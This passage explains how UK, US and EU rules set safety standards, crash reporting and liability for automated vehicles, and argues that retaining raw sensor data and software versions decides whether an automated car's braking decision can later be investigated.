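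The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a safety standard based on results. Under section 2, the government's safety principles must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. Such drivers can't see through a bus, so the standard may require a car to slow down beside one but hardly requires it to detect the feet of a pedestrian on the other side. Section 47 protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself, which removes some of the blame that otherwise falls on people who supervise in name only. In June 2025, the government said it planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

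Since 2021, a standing order from NHTSA has required companies in the United States to report crashes in which automated driving was on within 30 seconds of the impact. A June 2025 amendment raised the damage threshold, so companies no longer have to report every minor crash. They don't have to report mileage, and Teoh and colleagues found that companies had blacked out parts of nearly all the crash descriptions and some descriptions entirely. If a car has an event data recorder, federal rules require it to store data such as speed and braking in the seconds before a crash, but not what the software perceived. NHTSA can demand that information only in individual investigations, as it did after the collision in Santa Monica.

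Courts may put more pressure on companies to explain their systems' decisions. Zhang and colleagues expect liability to depend partly on whether the operator had enough information to override the system, and operators usually won't have enough when the hazard is hidden. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, a court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove and the injured person has shown that it is likely. A carmaker that can reconstruct why its car braked will be better able to rebut that presumption.

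Such a reconstruction requires the raw sensor data from the seconds before the action and the exact software version, so that an engineer can rerun the event without the suspect returns. The UN rule for lane keeping covers the software version but not the sensor data, and the American crash rules don't apply to a slowdown that ends without a crash. The company's choice of what to keep therefore determines whether anyone can investigate a case like the one beside the bus.
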